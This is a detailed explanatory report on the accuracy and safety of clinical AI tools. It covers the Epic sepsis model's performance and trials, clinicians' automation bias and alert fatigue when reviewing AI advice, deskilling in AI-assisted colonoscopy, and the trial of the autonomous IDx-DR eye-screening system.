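| **Share of encounters with sepsis** | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| **Positive predictive value** | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| **Threshold needed for 60% sensitivity** | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| **Median warning before sepsis** | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| **Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count** | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

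Version 2 outperformed version 1 at every site. On the same patients, version 1 had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values of 7% to 14%. About three-quarters or more of version 2's alerts were still false. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but not the highest positive predictive value, because sepsis was much rarer among its patients than among Oregon's. Thresholds also varied too widely for one hospital to safely copy another's. The threshold that identified 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory.

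The last row concerns the first hour after arrival. Epic advises hospitals not to use scores from that hour unless a complete blood count is available, because those scores are unreliable. At Michigan, 30% of septic patients met the sepsis criteria within the hour and without a blood count, so the researchers excluded them. If these patients count as missed, the share of Michigan's sepsis cases that the model identified falls from 60% to about 42% (0.6 × 0.7). They became septic soonest after arrival, so an alarm would have the least time to identify them.

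The new version depends much less on clinicians' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUCs fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 silently at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, discarding scores after the first lactate order reduced their AUC from 0.89 to 0.75, so their conclusion that accuracy remained good before treatment is somewhat too generous.

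Their main subject was the dispute over definitions. They applied three standard ones to the same 198,494 encounters.

| Definition | Main use | Cases found | AUC of version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sepsis-3** | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| **SEP-1** | Reporting hospital quality to Medicare | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| **Adult Sepsis Event** | CDC surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

One definition of sepsis yields two and a half times as many cases as another. The model's AUC is highest when sepsis is defined by SEP-1, although Epic trained it on Sepsis-3. A company and its critics could therefore report quite different AUCs for the same model without error. False alarms were a problem under all three definitions, and the positive predictive value did not exceed 50% at any threshold.

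In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1, according to figures from Epic that Wong and colleagues cite. The poor results of 2021 and 2024 therefore apply to software that many hospitals were still using.

### Why the same model scores 0.86 and 0.53

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports three very different AUCs from one set of patients at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals near Boston. The study ran version 2 of the model silently, without local retraining, during 31,951 hospitalisations, 1,049 of which involved sepsis.

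The first analysis used the usual method, which gives each patient a single score. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, and for everyone else it was the highest score of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86. At a threshold of 25, there were six false alerts for each correct one.

Clinicians, however, have to decide whether to act on the current score before they can know the highest score of the stay. For the second method, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score of the past two hours at each hour of a stay and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. They calculated an AUC for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, giving more weight to hours with more patients. The average was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each correct one.

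Part of the difference comes from which patients are compared. Half the Tufts patients without sepsis left within five hours, while the typical septic patient stayed almost a week. The first method counts it as a success when the model ranks a very sick patient above someone who came in with a sprained wrist and soon went home. Two days into a stay, the patients who were easy to rank have left, and the model has to find the next case among people who are all fairly ill. The results from Mass General Brigham fit this explanation. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.89 among all encounters, two-thirds of which were emergency visits that ended without admission, and 0.75 among patients whom the emergency department admitted.

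Score-by-score testing has sometimes given higher results than it did at Tufts. Wong and colleagues obtained 0.75 to 0.85 with a 12-hour horizon, and Dutta and colleagues obtained 0.84 with an eight-hour horizon. Both teams used locally retrained models, which probably helped. They also seem to have pooled scores from all stages of a stay, which would bring back some of the easy comparisons. The Tufts figure is probably closer to what a ward nurse would experience with an untuned model, while the other figures are probably closer to what a whole hospital could expect after tuning.

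The third figure concerns muting. Many hospitals silence further alerts for some hours after staff dismiss one, because otherwise the same patient could trigger a new alert every 15 minutes. Suppose a patient's score crosses the threshold at ten in the morning. A nurse finds no sign of infection and dismisses the alert, which mutes the software until six in the evening. The patient's score may rise sharply at three, but no alert will appear before she becomes septic at five. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting after every alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, close to chance. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often have an early false alarm, so muting hides the most important alerts.

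This finding complicates the advice of Wong and colleagues, who recommend muting to reduce the number of alerts, though they note that it cannot make the remaining ones more accurate. The figure of 0.53 needs some caution too, because an AUC covers all thresholds, while muting starts from alerts at one threshold. The simulation also doesn't account for a nurse who is worried by the first alert and checks the patient again an hour later. Still, muting gives staff some relief by removing warnings during hours when they may be needed, and a hospital that tests the model without muting will not measure that loss.

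### Do sepsis alerts help patients?

Accuracy alone does not show whether an alarm helps patients, because an inaccurate alarm may still speed up treatment for a few, and clinicians may already be acting when an accurate one goes off. Only a comparison of patients treated with and without alerts can show whether the alerts help. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports the one randomised study of version 1.

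MetroHealth spent two years preparing the study. The hospital first ran the model silently in its emergency department for nine months and found that a threshold of 5 would produce fewer than 12 alerts a day. About half of these would come before antibiotics, which suggested that alerts could lead to earlier treatment. The study then split patients into two groups by the last digit of their internal number. For one group, a flag appeared on the department's display board and the software notified a pharmacist. For the other, the software recorded alerts without showing them to anyone.

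| | Alert shown (285 patients) | Alert hidden (313 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| **Median time from arrival to antibiotics** | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours |
| **Median days alive and out of hospital, of 28** | 24.1 | 22.5 |
| **Deaths within 28 days** | 17 (6.0%) | 31 (9.9%) |

The first two differences were statistically significant, but the difference in deaths was not. If the alert had no effect on survival, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time. Patients who had the alert were no more likely to receive antibiotics, and staff did not diagnose more *C. difficile* infections among them. *C. difficile* is a gut bacterium that often multiplies after antibiotic treatment.

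In his talk, Tarabichi gives several reasons why a model with such a poor record helped, including the restriction to the emergency department and a definition of sepsis that counted only serious cases. He also stresses that the study tested how the alert added to clinicians' care, not the model by itself. The pharmacist was an important part of that care. Once a doctor had ordered antibiotics, the patient received them in a median of 0.4 hours with the alert and 0.7 hours without it. The prediction itself could not speed up delivery after the order, so this part of the gain came from how the hospital organised its response. The result therefore depended on the model, its users and the pharmacy together, and a hospital that installs only the model should not expect the same benefit.

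Results for other sepsis alerts are mixed. Researchers pooled the seven randomised studies they could find up to June 2024, which covered 3,409 patients with sepsis. The odds of death were 16% lower with alerts, but the plausible range was from 40% lower to 18% higher. Antibiotics arrived only about five minutes sooner on average.

A much larger trial followed in December 2024. Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, tested an alert on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals, with about 60,000 patients. Every ward began with the alert hidden, and every two months the researchers switched it on in five more wards, in random order, so they could compare wards with and without the alert in the same months. Significantly fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days when the alert was on, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary.

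The Saudi alert used a simple rule called qSOFA, not machine learning. The rule triggers an alert when a patient has at least two of three bedside signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. The nurse and the doctor both had to acknowledge the alert, and the hospitals also trained ward staff in how to respond, according to NEJM Journal Watch. As at MetroHealth, the organised response may have mattered more than how sophisticated the prediction was.

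More sophisticated alerts have not done consistently better. The review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a trial in which two machine-learning models predicted septic shock. Clinicians gave early treatment to 39.0% of patients in one arm and 38.9% in the other, and the alert had no material effect on shock or the timing of antibiotics. Another review, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, describes a Thai trial in which a machine-learning alert raised the share of patients receiving antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%. The median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 to 46 minutes, perhaps because the hospital was already giving them quickly.

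Studies without randomisation tend to report better results, but they are easy to misread. One before-and-after study of the Epic model reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis. Dutta and colleagues doubt the result because the study identified patients from billing codes, and because staff who are alert to sepsis record more mild cases. Suppose a hospital recognises 100 cases of sepsis and 10 patients die, a mortality of 10%. If an alert then leads staff to record 50 milder cases, of whom one dies, mortality falls to about 7% (11 of 150) even though the alert has saved nobody. Existing trends can also distort the results. In *Digital innovation in healthcare*, a study of 718,000 patients in English hospital trusts, mortality was lower at every trust after it introduced its screening tool, but only two of three trusts showed a significant improvement once the researchers allowed for the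 earlier decline.

Wong and colleagues did not study whether version 2 saves lives, and Dutta and colleagues never showed its scores to clinicians. Both teams call for research on outcomes. Version 2 has the strongest accuracy figures, but the only randomised evidence of benefit is for version 1.

### How loosely is the model coupled to the patient?

Version 1 was loosely coupled to treatment, mainly because clinicians did not depend on it. Perrow asks whether another method can reach the same goal, and sepsis care already had one. Doctors and nurses kept looking for infection themselves, and usually acted before the patient met the formal criteria. In Houston, where the alert was live, clinicians treated 3,180 septic patients for whom it never appeared. The alarm missed most cases at its usual threshold, but sepsis care continued, whereas the failure of a cooling system might halt a nuclear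 plant.

That count overstates the protection. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, a patient becomes a case only if somebody orders a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed is not in the data, so the Houston figures could not have shown an untreated case. Kamran and colleagues used a broader definition, and in 228 of their 3,766 sepsis cases (6%) nobody ordered antibiotics, fluids, a culture or lactate. Their study was about prediction, so it did not track these patients' outcomes.

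According to Kamran and colleagues, the 2021 study left out hospitalisations in which the model could have alerted staff. It therefore shows how clinicians performed without the alarm, but it can't show whether they became less watchful when a working alarm stayed silent. Clinicians had little reason to rely on version 1, but they might rely on version 2 because it is better. Version 2 would miss fewer cases, but each miss could be more dangerous because clinicians' independent checks, which made version 1's failures tolerable, would be weaker.

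The other part of Perrow's test is whether the process can wait, and sepsis care cannot wait long. At MetroHealth, a doctor ordered antibiotics a median of 0.6 hours after a visible alert, and the patient received them about 0.4 hours later. When the alert was hidden, the same steps took 1.4 and 0.7 hours. The totals are roughly one hour and two hours, although medians do not add exactly. At Emory, half of version 2's correct alerts came less than 1.9 hours before sepsis. For patients with alerts this late, a hospital that responded as fast as MetroHealth with its pharmacists could often give treatment in time, but one that took two hours would usually be late. This comparison is rough because it mixes two hospitals and two versions of the model, but it suggests that the time available for correcting an error depends on a pharmacist being free.

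Researchers have measured the harm from false alerts even less than the harm from missed cases. MetroHealth's finding that antibiotic use did not rise is somewhat reassuring, but all the patients in that study had triggered an alert, and the researchers compared them only with one another. If a nurse checks a false alarm and the patient she left gets worse in the meantime, the harmed patient is outside the study. Nurses in a quiet emergency department with fewer than 12 alerts a day may rarely face that choice. Staff would face it much more often in a crowded hospital using version 1 at Michigan's threshold, where seven of every eight flagged patients did not have sepsis.

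## How dependable is clinician review?

The loose-coupling argument depends more on clinician review than on any other protection, because review is the only one meant to apply to every result before anyone acts on it. The harm formula used a single number for the chance that review misses an error. Researchers have measured something close to that chance by deliberately showing clinicians wrong advice. The chance depends heavily on the kind of error, how the software presents it and the conditions in which the clinician works.

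### Two opposite failures

Automation bias leads clinicians to accept wrong results, and alert fatigue leads them to ignore correct alerts because they pay less attention when alerts are frequent and mostly false. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) add complacency, the assumption that an automated system is running smoothly and needs no watching. They consider it partly "learned carelessness", so they do not expect experts to be better protected than beginners.

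Both failures can be a reasonable response to experience. Suppose a thorough check takes two minutes. If a tool is wrong once in 10 results, a clinician finds an error for every 20 minutes of checking. If it is wrong once in 200, finding an error takes almost seven hours of checking, and few busy clinicians would keep checking thoroughly when nearly every check confirms that the tool was right.

A more accurate tool can be safer even if clinicians catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a weaker tool makes 100 errors per 1,000 results and clinicians catch 80% of them, while a better tool makes 5 and clinicians catch 20%. Clinicians then miss 20 errors per 1,000 results with the weaker tool and 4 with the better one, so a 20-fold reduction in the tool's errors yields only a fivefold reduction in missed errors.

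Alert fatigue follows from similar arithmetic. When seven of every eight flagged patients do not have sepsis, as with the first Epic model at Michigan, dismissing an alert without looking saves time and usually does no harm. The same tool can cause both alert fatigue and overreliance. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, only 30% of the alerts were correct, but the tool was right about 99% of the patients it did not flag, so staff would learn to doubt its alerts and to trust it when it gave none.

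### Planted errors in case histories and scans

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They diagnosed two cases without help, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over.

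About half the participants also saw an explanation, a heat map of the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. Without any model, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard model** | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| **Biased model** | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps could have exposed the bias, because some of them highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is a sign of age, not pneumonia. They made no significant difference to the harm, although the plausible range, from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, allows for a modest benefit. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result among 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. A model's predictions raised their accuracy from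 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it to only 88.5%, and that further increase could be due to chance.

These results pose a problem for the American exemption, which depends on clinicians being able to review the basis of a recommendation. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but the clinician still has to work out whether those parts are relevant to the disease. The experiment did not test the notes on inputs and missing data that the FDA recommends.

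The figures imply that, without heat maps, the software would help on average as long as fewer than about one in five predictions were biased (2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3) = 20%). It still would not help patients over 80, because the same bias would affect every prediction about them.

Experience gives some protection against automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that guides the patient's follow-up care, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

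| Radiologists | Correct rating after a right suggestion | Correct rating after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced (11)** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced (11)** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced (5)** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that even the most experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in practice, rated mammograms wrongly more often than correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The study compared readings after correct and incorrect suggestions, rather than readings with and without AI, so part of the difference in accuracy comes from the help that correct suggestions gave.

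A 2026 experiment with a commercial product did include unaided reading. Its ten readers came from England's breast screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience, according to *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues. They read the cases alone and then, six weeks later, with software that marked suspicious areas. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the results for 60 cases. When the software missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the software. When it marked a healthy breast, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so false marks did not mislead them and may have helped.

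One possible reason is that each mark carried a score out of 100, and a low score may have reassured a reader who was already suspicious. On one normal mammogram, where no mark scored above 35, six of the ten readers flagged an abnormality without the software and only two with it. When the software misses a cancer, the reader has no mark to evaluate. Eye tracking showed that readers looked only slightly less closely at the cancers the software had missed (0.44 fixations per second against 0.47), so they may have seen many of these cancers and judged them harmless.

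In one study, researchers chose difficult cases, and the software missed 14 of the 40 cancers. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* used a different set of 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, and found that radiologists had a higher average AUC with software than without. Readers do not always follow bad advice. In a Milan study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, they followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases.

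### Faulty advice from language models

Language-model advisers explain their advice in fluent prose, which might make their errors either easier to catch or more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

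Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the whole gap came from the three cases with flawed advice, at about 28 points each. The doctors had more than 12 minutes per case and were free to ignore the advice, but about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without advice, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

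*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions, then saw CORA's answers and citations and could revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study's published counts also let us calculate how well the doctors reviewed CORA's answers.

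| | CORA right | CORA wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right before seeing CORA's answer** | 473 | 48 | 521 |
| **Doctor right afterwards** | 577 | 31 | 608 |
| **All answers** | 644 | 92 | 736 |

The doctors caught about a third of CORA's errors, ending with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where it was wrong. They had been right in 48 of those cases before they saw its answer. They also ended with the wrong answer in 67 cases where CORA was right. On these questions CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, more often than the doctors who reviewed its answers. Someone who always picked the right answer when either the doctor's first answer or CORA's was correct would have scored 94%.

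The two also tended to fail on the same questions. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong at first in about 27 cases (215 × 92 ÷ 736), but there were 44. Some questions were presumably hard for both, and on those a second opinion adds less than its average accuracy suggests.

Makers provide citations so that clinicians can check the advice, but the citations had a particularly mixed effect. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for CORA in the citations, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a citation supported it. The numbers are small, and doctors whom CORA had already persuaded may have been more likely to see support in the source.

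### Do clinicians and software do better together?

Clinicians usually do better with good software than without it, but fewer trials show that the pair also does better than the software alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials. In the 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources. In the 2025 trial, it improved their decisions about patient care, but they took longer. In the 2026 trial, doctors improved whether the model gave the first opinion or the second. None of the three established that doctor and model together were better than the model alone.

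*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that clinicians could be dependable reviewers. Its cases came from general doctors' written requests to specialists, and specialists rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm. In a randomised study, 101 American doctors each wrote plans for six cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. They scored higher when AI was available, though still below many AI systems working alone.

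The chat records showed why. GPT-5.4 had often suggested an appropriate action that the doctor left out, and doctors had also thought of useful actions that the model missed. Adding all of the model's suggestions to the doctor's own plan would have outperformed both the doctor's plan and the model's. This works because more than 80% of the serious errors in the AI systems' advice were omissions. Copying every suggestion would be dangerous if a model's main fault were recommending harmful treatments.

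Some of the omissions may not have been mistakes. Wu and colleagues note that many concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor may not regard as part of the answer. Still, rejecting good advice is also an error, and a hospital that counts only the bad advice its clinicians catch will overestimate how much review helps.

### Correct alerts that clinicians left alone

The largest body of evidence from real patients comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on AI Consult, a tool used there that has a language model read the record while the clinician fills it in. The tool shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red pop-up for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge the pop-up but can then continue without changing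 anything.

Penda gave the tool to about half its clinicians, chosen at random within each clinic, and ran it invisibly for the others. This let Penda measure how often clinicians overrode an alert. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved. Penda then improved the tool's speed, coached its staff, and told clinicians how their rate of unresolved warnings compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest.

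Independent doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, reviewed a sample of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study's figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 49% of visits with the tool and 57% without it. In the first month, before the coaching, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% and could have been due to chance. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis. The reviewers also often disagreed about what counted as an error.

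A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues), followed more than 9,000 Penda patients in 2025 to test whether they did better when clinicians had the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had it and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. Clinicians' notes, diagnoses and treatment plans were better with the tool. The trial added no incentives to use it, so the results are closer to what a hospital would get by installing software and letting staff use it as they wish.

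An expert panel in the trial also examined 1,000 red alerts. It judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 of them and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice completely in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of these decisions unjustified. At most 232 of the unjustified decisions were complete refusals, so in at least 484 the clinician had followed some or all of the advice.

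False alarms can't be the main reason for ignoring alerts as accurate as these. Korom and colleagues found a more practical reason, which was timing. Penda had first considered running the tool when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan to the patient and found it uncomfortable to take it back. Other clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had already gone to collect the medicine. A prescription is easy to change before the pharmacy fills it, so by Perrow's tests the process allowed for delay, but clinicians were somewhat less free to change the plan once they had discussed it with the patient. Penda now runs the tool each time a clinician finishes a section of the record.

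### The cost of disagreeing

Penda's peer comparisons made clinicians less likely to ignore good advice but could also encourage them to accept bad advice. A visit ends with an unresolved warning whether the clinician rejects one of the 42 poor recommendations or ignores one of the 918 good ones. Penda never required its staff to obey the alerts, and it used the figures for coaching and recognition. A hospital that tied such a measure to pay or discipline would give staff a reason to accept bad advice, which would appear in its records as good compliance.

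According to RSNA, Dratsch suggests that clinicians are less prone to automation bias when they feel accountable for their own decisions. A hospital can act on this by checking whether a decision was right rather than whether it matched the software. That takes more work because someone has to review the case.

Time also limits what a reviewer can do. In the English mammography experiment, readers spent a median of 25 seconds on a case when the software marked nothing and 34 seconds when it made four or more marks, so even a safeguard that only adds marks takes up reading time. Janhonen and colleagues argue that pressure to work faster can turn decision support into "decision substitution", in which the software in effect decides. They would apply the term to any tool too complex for anyone to assess its reasons in the time a clinician reasonably has, whatever its maker calls it.

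Some health systems are moving further away from individual review. Wu and colleagues describe a shift towards clinicians overseeing and auditing AI systems instead of checking each result, partly because there are too many recommendations to keep reviewing them one by one. An audit can find a pattern of errors that no single reviewer would notice, but usually only after the patients have been treated.

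### Losing the skill to review

Clinicians can also become less able to work without the software. The hospital would then lose both a reviewer of the software's output and someone who can do the task when the software fails. Earlier evidence that decision support erodes existing skills was limited, but a 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues reported a decline in skill among experienced specialists.

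The study covered four Polish centres that began using AI in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, at the end of 2021. The software helps doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. According to The ASCO Post, the 19 doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI before the centres introduced it with those done without AI afterwards.

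| | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| **Without AI, before its introduction** | 795 | 28.4% |
| **Without AI, after its introduction** | 648 | 22.4% |
| **With AI** | 734 | 25.3% |

The six-point fall was statistically significant, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 points. HMP Global Learning Network reports that it remained after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex. Earlier randomised trials found that doctors detected more adenomas with AI than without it. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, says in Healthcare in Europe that the doctors working without AI in those trials may not have been performing at their usual standard.

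The study's design leaves other explanations open. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, describes it as observational, and doctors were not randomly assigned to AI exposure. The patients or the workload may have changed between the two periods. Doctors using AI also found fewer adenomas than the same centres had found earlier without it. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, but a change in the patients could also explain it. The decline varied greatly between centres, as The Hospitalist notes. The share of examinations that found cancer rose from 0.8% to 1.2%, though this is based on only 14 cancers.

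The decline was also surprisingly fast. The study ended in March 2022, about three months after routine use began, which is a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have paid less attention when the AI's usual marks were missing from the screen. That would be no better for patients, but it would need a different remedy, because regular practice without AI restores a skill but may do little for attention.

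Clinicians can also learn from the software. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another colonoscopy study, describes reassuring evidence of learning. At Penda, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the warnings, and stayed at 45% to 50% among the others. Clinicians seem to have learned to avoid the mistakes before the tool pointed them out. One difference from colonoscopy may be that a Penda clinician decides first and then gets a comment, while the colonoscopy software may point out a growth before the doctor has found it.

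### When review is a real check

Review can be more independent when the clinician decides first and the software checks the decision, as happens at Penda. The clinician keeps getting practice at making decisions, and if the software silently fails, the original decision stands. Janhonen and colleagues note that researchers proposed at least 25 years ago that automation be used for monitoring instead of decision support. Clinicians may still become careless if they expect the software to catch their mistakes.

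Asking clinicians to give their own answer before seeing the software's is a weaker version of the same idea. The doctors in Chanda's study did this and still gave up 17 of their 48 correct answers when CORA was wrong. But recording the first answer at least lets a hospital see how often its reviewers change a right answer to a wrong one, which it can't learn from the final decision alone.

Designers can also change what the software shows. Janhonen and colleagues describe one study that reduced errors by withholding some AI suggestions, and another whose researchers recommended showing several possible diagnoses for a heart tracing instead of one. The mammography results suggest accepting more false marks in return for fewer missed cancers, because readers can dismiss a false mark. But more marks take longer to read and may eventually cause alert fatigue.

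A second program can check the first and isn't subject to fatigue. Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from different companies outperformed a model reviewing its own work, probably because their errors overlapped less. The gains depended on a strong model as the final reviewer, and some combinations did worse than the best single model.

Human reviewers are most useful when they can get information the software lacks. Janhonen and colleagues give the example of a program that classifies a patient as ready to go home, although he cannot climb stairs and lives in a building with no other way up. A nurse who asks about his home can catch the error in a minute. A radiologist looking at the same image as the software has no extra information, and has to rely on skill, attention and enough time.

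A hospital can test whether its own staff have these advantages. It could give them past cases with known outcomes, include some wrong software results, and have them work at the pace of an ordinary shift. Counting the wrong results they accept and the right ones they reject would show how dependable their review is. Repeating the test on a busy winter afternoon would show how much their accuracy depends on having time.

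## What changes when no clinician checks the result?

Some makers have removed clinician review, so the patient's safety depends on the software's accuracy and any later safeguards. If reviewers catch as few errors as some experiments suggest, removing them may do less harm than one would expect. The best-studied example is IDx-DR, which its maker, Digital Diagnostics, now sells as LumineticsCore. It detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that is a leading cause of blindness among working-age adults.

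### How IDx-DR reaches a result

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested a system operated by staff in doctors' offices who had never photographed an eye before and had four hours of training. The operator takes two photographs of each eye with a retinal camera, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. Within seconds, an algorithm checks whether the photographs show the right area and are clear enough. If three attempts fail, the operator widens the patient's pupils with drops and can make three more. About three-quarters of participants did not need the drops.

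A second algorithm then analyses the photographs. It has separate detectors for signs of the disease, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines their outputs to report whether "more than mild" retinopathy was detected. A positive result can also mean macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. A patient with a positive result needs to see an eye specialist. After a negative result, the appropriate care is another test in 12 months, according to *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*. If the photographs never reach the required quality, the software gives no result about the disease, and the patient still needs an eye examination.

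In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous AI diagnostic system it had authorised in any field of medicine, for adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the manufacturer assumes contractual liability for the system in place of the clinician, and calls the arrangement exceptional. Eyenuk's EyeArt, a similar system, followed in 2020. *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease* reports that EyeArt has a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 88%.

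### The trial of 900 patients

The trial took place in 2017 at 10 primary-care sites in the United States. Once the software had its photographs, professional photographers took wider ones and scanned the thickness of each retina. Experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these images without knowing the software's results. The company, then called IDx, funded the trial, but an outside organisation held the software so that the company could not alter it. Of the 900 people enrolled, 819 had both a usable grade and a result from the software.

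| | More than mild disease | No or mild disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detected** | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| **Not detected** | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| **Total** | 198 | 621 | 819 |

These counts give a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%. Most accounts of the trial quote 87.2% and 90.7%, which are also correct. Partway through, the researchers recruited extra patients with poorly controlled blood sugar because they needed more cases of the disease. The patients in this group who didn't have the disease might not be typical, so the researchers adjusted the specificity to estimate what it would have been without the extra recruitment. The small difference in sensitivity comes from the statistical model they used to estimate it.

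Of the 852 patients with a usable grade, 819 (96%) had photographs good enough for the software to give a result. Ten of the other 33 had the disease. Counting those ten as missed would lower the sensitivity to 83% (173 ÷ 208), but clinics that refer everyone whose photographs fail would not miss them. Another 40 patients had no completed grade from the reading centre. If the software had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

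The software detected severe disease more reliably than moderate disease. It detected all 16 cases of proliferative retinopathy, the advanced stage in which fragile new blood vessels grow, and 37 of the 38 cases that the photographs showed to be sight-threatening. The other 24 of its 25 missed cases were moderate. The thickness scans revealed macular oedema that the photographs did not show. When the researchers also used those scans to identify sight-threatening cases, the software had detected 47 of 51 (92%).

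A human reader would not necessarily have done better. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases on the same grading scale. Those studies involved different patients, so the comparison is loose. The software's results also depended on the setting. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity in the laboratory, where the experts graded the same photographs the software analysed. In the trial, the experts' photographs covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's.

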